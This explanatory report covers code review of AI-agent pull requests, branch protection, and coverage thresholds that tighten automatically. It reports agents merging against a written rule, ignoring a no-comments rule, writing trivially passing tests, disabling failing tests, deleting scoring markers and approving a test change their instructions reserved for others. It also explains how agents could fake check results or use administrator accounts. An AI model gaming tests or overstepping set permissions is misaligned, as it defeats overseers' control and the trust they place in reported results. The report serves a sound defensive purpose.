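| At least one written comment | 39 | 21 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 47 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 32 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting, so the extra load went mostly into approvals without comments. Over half of human-reviewed changes had already gone through without a comment, so agents didn't create the habit.

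Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and the revert rate fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some of the best evidence that a company can reduce human review without an obvious loss of quality. It covers many months of ordinary work at one company, and none of its employees took part in the analysis.

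This evidence still doesn't isolate the effect of human review. Automated review grew as human review shrank, so automated review may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents and poor maintainability, and that growth in volume can dilute revert rates. They claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

### One person for each agent's change

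In open-source projects, the person who checks an agent's work often works alone. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, a study with Daqing Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology, classified 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. In 78.9 percent, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and edited it. In another 9.8 percent, one person reviewed it and nobody edited it. (The reported count for the larger group, 19,488, is actually 77.1 percent of the total, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

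Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* quotes Raida as saying that small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests also relied mostly on one reviewer. Projects merged 81.2 percent of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3 percent of those that several people handled. Single reviewers mostly handled new features, groups mostly handled fixes, and the study didn't measure later bugs or reverts, so the similar merge rates don't show whether a second reviewer helps.

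Other studies suggest that when only one person reviews a change, it is often the person who asked for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the pull request's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5 percent of human ones. But in roughly half of the monthly project records with reviewed agent code, there was no author-only review.

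*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories. A person took part in 42 percent of the reviewed agent pull requests and 47 percent of the reviewed human ones. The content of their comments differed much more. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human work, so some of what looks like review is people telling an agent what to do next.

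### Approvals that an agent submitted

All these studies rely on platform records, which identify accounts but not necessarily the people who made the decisions. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every merge into the main branch needed passing tests and approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges over the next two weeks, excluding those by dependency bots, met both conditions.

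In 71 of them (27 percent), the only approval came from an agent working through Manji's account. Manji made some of those decisions and had the agent submit them, but left others to the agent and kept no record of which were which. Over a slightly longer period, agents issued 88 approval commands, and 57 ran a script that approved a change only if every automatic check had passed. The agent had also reviewed the code, but the platform recorded each approval exactly as if Manji had read the change.

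The Rochester figures may have the same ambiguity. That study excluded agents' edits by searching the commit records for names such as "claude" or "codex". An agent that commits under a developer's name and leaves no marker would count as a human editor, so the 78.9 percent may include changes that no person edited.

Bashi AI has only three engineers, and Manji, who describes the review process, helped run it. But a survey of the other two provides information the records can't: both said that review had mattered when it checked a change against something outside the diff. For the bank-statement library, that might be the fact that one bank records refunds as negative payments. The maintainers in METR's study used the same kind of knowledge.

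### How the Claude Code team reviews Claude's code

At Anthropic, Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code and does most of the reviewing. Wang et al. (2026) describe the process in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent with no memory of the session reads the diff. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.

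A classifier then decides how many people must approve a change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists the tiers. Documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a switch need no human approval. Ordinary product changes and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater need one person's approval, and the riskiest code needs two people's. A second classifier can call for human approval even when the first has not. Unlike at Bashi AI, an agent's approval never counts as a person's, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critique by an independent developer.

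The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without raising the revert or incident rates. It tracks human approvals, human comments and waiting time. It is therefore reducing one proxy metric, human time, and relying on two others, the revert and incident rates, to detect any harm.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If the changes were exactly double and 40 percent, the number of reverts would have risen by 20 percent (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) on twice the output. But the post describes no comparison group, and improvements in the models, the tests or the automated reviewers could have contributed, so the figures don't show the effect of removing human approval alone.

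Anthropic introduced a commercial version of its reviewer in March, and ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* quotes the company saying that approval was "still a human call". But by October, the lowest-risk changes to Claude Code needed no human approval. Anthropic's customer guidance, *ai in the pr review loop*, still calls for a rule that the owner of the affected code must approve a change.

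The team also describes some failures, including a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight. As a result, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. The article's summary mentions "a control the team says it does not yet have" but doesn't name it.

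The independent critique identifies a different gap. Every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all miss the same bugs. If five reviewers each missed 30 percent of bugs independently, all five would miss only 0.2 percent. But if a shared weakness hides one bug in ten from all of them, they will miss at least 10 percent, no matter how many reviewers are added. To look for such weaknesses, paddo had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed, including a refund that the program counted twice.

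Those figures are rough because twelve of the 29 reviews concerned a single pull request, some code changed between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Still, they suggest that the choice of reviewers matters as well as the number. A person who knows the product would also have different blind spots.

### Dropping human code review

StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone much further than Vercel or Anthropic in removing human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. Willison (2026), a developer who saw a demonstration, compares the approach to a "Dark Factory", where nobody looks at what the agents produce.

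The team first tried ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true". It now uses scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model estimates the fraction of attempts that would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous on the real ones.

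There are serious arguments for this. A reviewer who approves without comment may have checked nothing, whereas a scenario runs the program every time. Scenarios can also reveal faults that are hard to see in code. In SpecBench, tests that combined features exposed programs whose parts didn't work together. Maintainers have also merged performance fixes that a simple measurement would have ruled out. The number of scenario runs can also grow with the number of agents, unlike human attention.

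The weak points are in the scorer. If agents keep revising the code until the scenarios succeed, the scenarios are no longer a held-out test. The model that judges satisfaction may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. A copy of Slack is only as accurate as its builders' knowledge of Slack. Scenarios cover only what somebody thought to include. In METR's study, maintainers refused about 60 percent of the agent patches that had passed hidden tests. StrongDM's scenarios may well be better than those tests, but McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates to show it.

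Vercel's result doesn't fill this gap, because its 671 unreviewed changes were low risk by design. Vercel kept human approval for authentication and security code, which is the kind StrongDM sells. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also objects that removing people from both writing and reviewing code upsets how the law assigns responsibility for software. Better scenarios wouldn't resolve this objection, though a company could still name a person who is accountable for each release.

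### Requiring a person for every merge

Requiring a person to approve every merge at least makes clear who was supposed to review each change. It also doesn't depend on a classifier to recognise danger, and a knowledgeable reviewer can object to problems that may never show up as reverts or incidents, such as code that will be hard to change next year. For a small team with a dozen changes a week, the rule takes little effort to follow, and the evidence from larger companies gives the team little reason to drop it.

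As the volume of changes grows, a company can keep requiring approval while reviewers read less and less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a larger load led to more silent approvals per person but hardly any more reviews with comments. Bashi AI required approval from a second account, but its rule let an agent supply that approval. SOC 2, a common security audit, requires companies to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but according to Manji it doesn't prescribe review by two people.

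Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and has time to read 200 of them carefully. A hundred of the changes are risky, and they contain 80 percent of the faults. If the team must approve every change and spreads its careful reading evenly, it reads the code behind about 20 percent of the faults and approves the other changes without careful reading.

Now suppose that a classifier flags 92 percent of the risky changes, the rate Vercel reports for security, and raises no false alarms. The team reads those 92 changes and a random 108 of the other 908. Its careful reading then covers

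0.92 × 80 + (108/908) × 26.4 ≈ 77

percent of the faults, where 26.4 is the percentage of faults in the changes that the classifier didn't flag. The same hours of reading cover almost four times as many faults. False alarms would reduce the advantage, and so would a classifier that was worse at finding risky changes than Vercel's is reported to be.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes another way to reduce reviewers' workload. Up to seven specialised agents examine each change, and a coordinating agent approves clean code and blocks serious problems. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs accurately, but a team that lets such a system decide what people read also needs to know what it misses. In the example, the 108 randomly chosen changes include about one of the eight risky changes that the classifier failed to flag. If the team spent its spare hours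 only on rereading flagged changes, it would see none of those eight.

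## Who may change the scorer, the threshold and the main branch

Duncan Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, a set of apps and the server they connect to. Agents write most of the code. He gave them a written rule never to merge, but an agent merged a change on 24 September 2026. Four days later he began enforcing the rule with a permission on the server, which now refuses any agent's request to merge. Grazier (2026) reports in *Only the Human Merges* that no agent had merged in the seven weeks since.

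Another rule in the same repository, which told the agents not to put comments in the code, remained a written instruction. Seven weeks later the code had about 1,200 new comments. Grazier calls each of them a small, defensible exception. Unlike a permission, a written rule lets the agent decide when an exception is justified.

Grazier's agents also can't close a task, choose what to work on next, answer their own questions or start a release. A panel of reviewer agents reads every change but can only advise. As a result, everything waits for Grazier. The repository gained about 22 commits a day in its first 108 days, and he keeps up by working on one branch at a time and limiting each change to 1,500 hand-written lines.

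In *The Agent That Never Merges*, Allen Hutchison (2026), one of two founders of the start-up Vycari, also leaves merging to a human. The pipeline he describes reads the open issues overnight, picks the oldest one that is ready, writes the code and responds to an automated reviewer's comments. Agents write most of the issues too, so the merge is often the first point at which a founder looks closely. However, Vibe Index, a directory of agent plugins, lists a companion plugin from the same project that merges code, but only updates to outside libraries.

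These are two small companies' accounts of their own setups, and one forbidden merge can't show how often agents break written rules. By contrast, Ulrich's *How a beagle-shaped AI agent ships code to madewithvuejs.com* describes an agent that can merge and deploy its own work on a site that lists software projects. Two bugs followed one deployment, and the first he describes only cut off some text on an internal page. A team can reasonably accept that risk for a directory of projects and refuse it for software that holds private data, as Grazier does.

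### What the server can enforce

Suppose the three maintainers of the bank-statement library want their agent to open pull requests but never to merge one or weaken a test without a person's approval. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings they would need. A protected branch accepts a change only if it meets conditions the repository's administrators have set.

| Setting on the main branch | What it prevents |
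|---|---|
| Require an approved pull request | Pushing code straight to the main branch |
| Require review by code owners | Changing a test without its owner's approval |
| Dismiss approvals after new commits | Adding code to a pull request after its approval |
| Accept a check only from a named app | Reporting a pass without running the tests |
| Apply the rules to administrators | Merging through an administrator's account |

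A file called CODEOWNERS lists the people responsible for particular files or folders, known as code owners. Their review is mandatory only if the branch rule also requires it, so Kertos' *Ensure code owner approval is required for owned code changes* tells companies to check for both the file and the rule. CODEOWNERS is itself in the repository and needs an owner. Otherwise a patch could quietly remove the tests from it, and the next patch could change the tests with anyone's approval.

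The list should cover more than the test files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, counts expected outputs, timeouts, retries and test selection among the things an agent can alter to get a better result. For the library, the list should therefore include the sample statement, the timing script and the files that determine which checks the server runs.

Tying each check to a named app matters because any account with write access can normally set the result of any check, so an agent could mark the tests as passed when they had never run. GitHub also allows a merge when a required check was skipped, so an edit that causes the test job to be skipped may let untested changes into the branch. The named app wouldn't prevent that, but requiring an owner to approve edits to the job's settings file could.

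Whether the rules in the table work depends on which account the agent uses. By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators, and in a company of two or three people the founders are usually administrators. An agent that works through a founder's account may be exempt from every rule in the table. At Bashi AI, the rule requiring a second account didn't stop agents from approving changes through the technical lead's account. The agent needs its own account, with write but not admin permission, and no access to the approver's password or keys. A separate account also lets someone who works alone approve the agent's pull requests, since GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own.

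### Scoring code outside the repository

Control of the scorer matters most where tests have replaced reviewers. Base Power's *Merge, Don’t Queue* explains that nobody at the company could thoroughly review 200 pull requests a week. Its engineers therefore started running before each merge the slow, realistic tests that most teams run overnight or before a release. Changes get merged by passing those tests, so anyone who can edit the tests can decide what gets merged.

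File ownership protects the scoring code but not everything that code reads, such as the markers the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted. For stronger protection, a team can keep the scorer where the agent has no access, as Anthropic's researchers did with a remote scoring service. Thresholds can be outside the repository too. Salesforce, which runs its customers' code on its own servers, requires tests to cover at least 75 percent of that code before it goes into production. Blue Canvas' *Configuring protected branches* describes an option to apply the same minimum earlier, at the merge. A team that switches off this earlier check still has to meet Salesforce's requirement.

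A disadvantage of keeping the threshold outside the repository is that somebody may change it without the other developers noticing, because the change doesn't appear in the code history that everyone can read. The team should record each change and the reason for it.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a system that makes the same kind of change across thousands of software components and hides the workings of its checks from the agent. The agent has a single tool for checking its work, which runs different verifiers depending on what the component contains. If a component uses the build system Maven, for example, the Maven verifier builds it and runs its tests. The agent gets back a short success message or the relevant errors. The system runs all the verifiers again before opening a pull request, and doesn't open one if any verifier fails.

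This spares the agent from reading long logs and learning how each build system works. It gives less protection against weakened tests, because the tests are still in the code that the agent edits. Some of Spotify's agents switched off tests that failed at random, so the company added a language model that compares the finished change with the original instructions. This judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent went beyond its instructions. The agent then corrects itself about half the time, so roughly one session in eight ends with an unresolved veto. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of those vetoes were right or how many weakened tests it let through.

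The agent can't push code either, since other software does that. Even an agent that fooled the judge would only have produced a pull request.

### How often agents edit tests and build settings

Agents routinely edit existing tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1,500 of 4,882 agent pull requests, or 31 percent, modified existing tests. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23 percent of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13 percent of other commits.

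People seem to change existing tests even more often than agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, 18,375 of which showed signs of an agent's involvement. Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than the human ones but modified and deleted them less often. Among pull requests that changed both tests and product code, 21.7 percent of the agent-supported ones modified a test of the code they had changed, compared with 26.4 percent of the human ones.

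Most of these edits are probably ordinary maintenance, since a test has to change when developers deliberately change the behaviour it checks. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed.

The clearest sign of weakening in Milanese and colleagues' data is a test that still runs the code but has lost all its checks on the result. This happened to 458 of the 57,858 tests modified in agent-supported pull requests (0.79 percent) and 1,658 of the 336,752 modified in human ones (0.49 percent). The agent-supported rate is 1.6 times as high overall, but the losses are concentrated in a few projects, and the statistical model estimates a lower rate for agent-supported pull requests than for human ones in a typical repository. Some of the tests may have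 had their checks moved to a shared helper function. The count also misses subtler edits, such as changing an expected total to match a wrong answer, and any edit that a reviewer rejected. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more or less often than humans.

Agents change build settings less often. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied the files that tell a server how to test and release code. Of about 33,600 agent pull requests, 2,383 (7 percent) changed such a file. Maintainers merged 68 percent of these and 72 percent of the rest. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found 387 agent pull requests that changed build files, after manual checks removed 245 false matches based on file names. None of these figures separates out changes to a coverage threshold, which may be set in either kind of file or in an outside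 service.

It is harder to tell whether such edits are legitimate. Ghaleb found that automated runs succeeded about equally often with and without a change to these files (75.6 and 74.9 percent), and takes this as a sign that the changes are reliable. But a run is also more likely to succeed if the change removes a check. A merge is somewhat better evidence because somebody accepted the change, though they may not have read it closely.

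People who know the full story could still disagree about whether a change to the checks is acceptable. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request that failed to build because of a version conflict. A revision reduced the number of style checks and let the build continue when they failed, temporarily, until someone could write a proper fix. That is reasonable if the fix arrives, but otherwise the checks stay weak indefinitely. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) avoids such judgements by counting every edit to a test file as reward hacking, even when the agent's answer was correct. That rule suits an experiment in which the agent has been told to leave the tests alone, but it would misclassify much ordinary work.

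If the library's team sent every edit of an existing test to its owner, about three in ten agent pull requests could need an extra review. The team could exempt new tests and send the owner only deletions, skipped tests and changed checks. In Milanese and colleagues' data, agent-supported pull requests removed or rewrote a check in about 14 percent of the tests they modified.

### Thresholds that tighten automatically

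A one-way threshold, which programmers often call a ratchet, becomes stricter without anyone's approval but needs a person to loosen it. If L is the current limit, c the latest coverage and m a safety margin, the new limit is

L_new = max(L, c − m).

If the limit is 80 percent and the margin is half a point, coverage of 81.2 percent raises the limit to 80.7 percent, while coverage of 80.3 percent leaves it unchanged. No result can lower the limit, so a request to lower it to 79 percent goes to a person.

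Tightening a limit and loosening it are treated differently because the errors have different consequences. A limit that is too strict holds up a good patch, which somebody is usually waiting for, while one that is too loose lets through bad patches that perhaps nobody looks at again. In an unattended loop, there may be nobody waiting for the good patch, so the harness needs to report what the limit has blocked.

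Automatic tightening can also make the limit too strict. If the limit is a running time and always moves to the fastest measurement so far, a lucky measurement becomes the new standard, and later versions that are just as fast will rarely meet it. Averaging several timings before tightening, or leaving a margin wider than the noise, avoids most of this problem.

Padding the code can also make it harder to clean up later. Suppose the library has 5,000 lines, of which tests run 4,000, and an agent adds 500 trivial lines with tests. Coverage rises from 80 to 81.8 percent, and the ratchet moves the limit to 81.3. If a maintainer later deletes the useless lines, coverage returns to 80 percent and the limit blocks the deletion. A person may therefore need to confirm large increases as well as decreases.

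### A patch that leaves coverage at 79.6 percent

Suppose the limit is a plain 80 percent and the library is exactly at it, with 4,000 of 5,000 lines covered. A patch arrives that leaves coverage at 79.6 percent. At least two very different patches could do this. One adds 25 untested lines that handle refunds from a new bank:

4,000 / 5,025 = 79.6 percent.

The other deletes 100 well-tested lines that nothing uses any more:

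3,900 / 4,900 = 79.6 percent.

The refund patch adds a risk, and the deletion probably makes the library easier to maintain. Both changes get the same score, so the person deciding needs to see which lines changed. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents before deployment, has a suitable rule for such cases. A failed test blocks deployment, but coverage below the minimum is referred to a person. The table shows what each of the three decisions would do after the refund patch.

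| Decision | Coverage after the merge | Limit for the next patch | What the next patch can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tests for 20 of the lines | 80.0% | 80% | Add no untested lines unless it also adds tests |
| Grant one exception | 79.6% | 80% | Merge only if it raises coverage |
| Lower the limit to 79% | 79.6% | 79% | Add 38 untested lines |

**Adding tests** does not change the limit, and the agent can do it without asking. Before merging, a person should see evidence that the new tests check something, because a test counts towards coverage even if it never checks the result. One way to get this evidence is to break the refund code on purpose, for example by treating refunds as payments, and confirm that a test fails. The expected totals should come from a real statement or the bank's documentation. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model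 context may share the same mistaken assumptions.

The reviewer should also look for mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test that replaces the statement reader with a mock may never use the bank's actual format. In the study of over-mocked tests, 36 percent of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of other test commits. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents tested boundary cases such as zero and missing values more often than people did, but that the agents' tests gave less stable results. Running the new tests several times before adding them to the scorer would reveal some of that instability.

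For the deletion, testing 20 more lines would also restore coverage to 80 percent, but the tests would have to cover code that the patch didn't touch. Requiring them might be useful, but it has nothing to do with whether the deletion is safe.

**Granting an exception** suits the deletion better. The person granting it should confirm that nothing inside or outside the repository calls the deleted code. For the refund patch, they should know why it can't wait for tests, what would happen if the 25 lines were wrong, and who will write the tests and by when. The exception also needs a plan for the next patch. Coverage is now below the limit, so even a spelling correction will fail the check until somebody covers another 20 lines. If the team responds by exempting every patch, it will in effect have lowered the limit without deciding to.

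An agent shouldn't grant the exception itself. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 acted as approver, with instructions that ruled out changes to tests. A release owner asked it to disable a test that was holding up a word game. The model refused because this would leave the game's answer checker with no tests. The release owner then proposed commenting out only the failing check, with a note to fix it later, and the model approved. The narrower change was defensible and wouldn't have harmed players, but the instructions had left that decision to somebody else. This was only one run, but it resembles what happened to Grazier's rule about comments.

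Lowering the limit affects every later patch, so one blocked patch isn't enough evidence for doing it. The person should see which patches the limit has blocked over the past few months, how many of those were good, and which others a 79 percent limit would have admitted. The request should come in a separate pull request so that nobody approves it along with the refunds change.

A better metric might be to require tests for 80 percent of new lines. The deletion would pass because it adds none, and the refund patch would fail until tests covered 20 of its 25 lines. Some developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted a similar check from AI tools, with reports on which behaviour remained untested in a specific change instead of the whole codebase. Switching to this metric would change the scorer, so a person should approve it, preferably after seeing how past patches would have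 scored.

### Medical devices: authorising changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for a similar problem. A manufacturer may want to keep improving the AI in an authorised medical device, but significant changes normally need a new authorisation. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

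The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new submission for each. The current guidance, from August 2025, followed a version that the FDA issued in December 2024, according to the National Law Review.

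For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If a retrained version finds only 89 percent, the manufacturer can't lower the criterion to 88 percent and release it to hospitals, because that would depart from the authorised plan. Using the software to look for tumours would also be outside the plan. Such departures would generally require a new submission, and Mondaq summarises the guidance on when one is needed.

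A team can apply the same distinction between a change made under the plan and a change to the plan in a code repository. Adding tests for the refund code is a change under the plan, while lowering the coverage limit changes the plan. Meta's move from P25 to P50 likewise changed the plan, even though each later merge complied with it. It also helps to write the acceptance criteria before anyone knows the result.

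The comparison fails in several ways. The FDA is an outside body with legal powers, whereas a software team usually approves its own rules and an administrator can switch them off. A device plan covers a limited number of specific modifications, but people often use agents because they don't know in advance what needs changing. The library's team could authorise "faster date handling" ahead of time, but not a fix for a fault that an agent will discover next week. A review designed for occasional device updates would also be impractical for hundreds of pull requests a week. A team can often revert a bad merge within minutes, while a missed stroke can't be undone. For most software, full advance review of every kind of change would take more work than it saved.

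### When a locked threshold goes stale

Locked thresholds become outdated. An 80 percent limit that suited the library two years ago may now block sensible deletions, and a time limit set on an old computer means little on a new one. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, developers wanted risk signals based on their own codebase's history of failures instead of generic thresholds. Delay is another drawback. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) attributes delays of about 16 to 50 hours to agents' changes to test and release settings, but it still recommends required owners and no automatic merging for those files.

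Some people respond by removing the checks. In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou discusses a programmer who stopped requiring checks before changes reached his main branch, because a thirty-minute build couldn't keep up with his agents. Danjou, who sells software for queueing merges, accepts this as a legitimate trade-off but says people should describe it as one. He thinks it would be better to make the checks faster. A faster build would remove the most common reason for wanting to bypass a sound threshold, though it wouldn't help with one that measures the wrong thing.

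Locking a threshold only restricts who can loosen it. The lock does harm if nobody reconsiders the threshold, so the team needs a regular date for reviewing it and a record of the patches it has blocked. If a maintainer reads 20 randomly chosen blocked patches and finds 15 of them good, the 95 percent interval for the true share of good patches runs from about 53 to 89 percent, so most of the blocked patches are probably worth having. But if one of the other five would have produced wrong monthly totals, the team should look for a threshold that separates it from the good ones before lowering the current one.

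Tests can also become outdated while still passing, so they don't block any changes. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The loop's scores don't reveal such a test, so its owner has to look for it when the behaviour changes.

Urgent fixes need a faster route. If a security patch arrives at night and coverage is 79.6 percent, the team shouldn't have to wait for a meeting about the limit. One on-call maintainer could have permission to grant an exception that leaves the limit unchanged, applies only to that patch, and creates a task for the missing tests.
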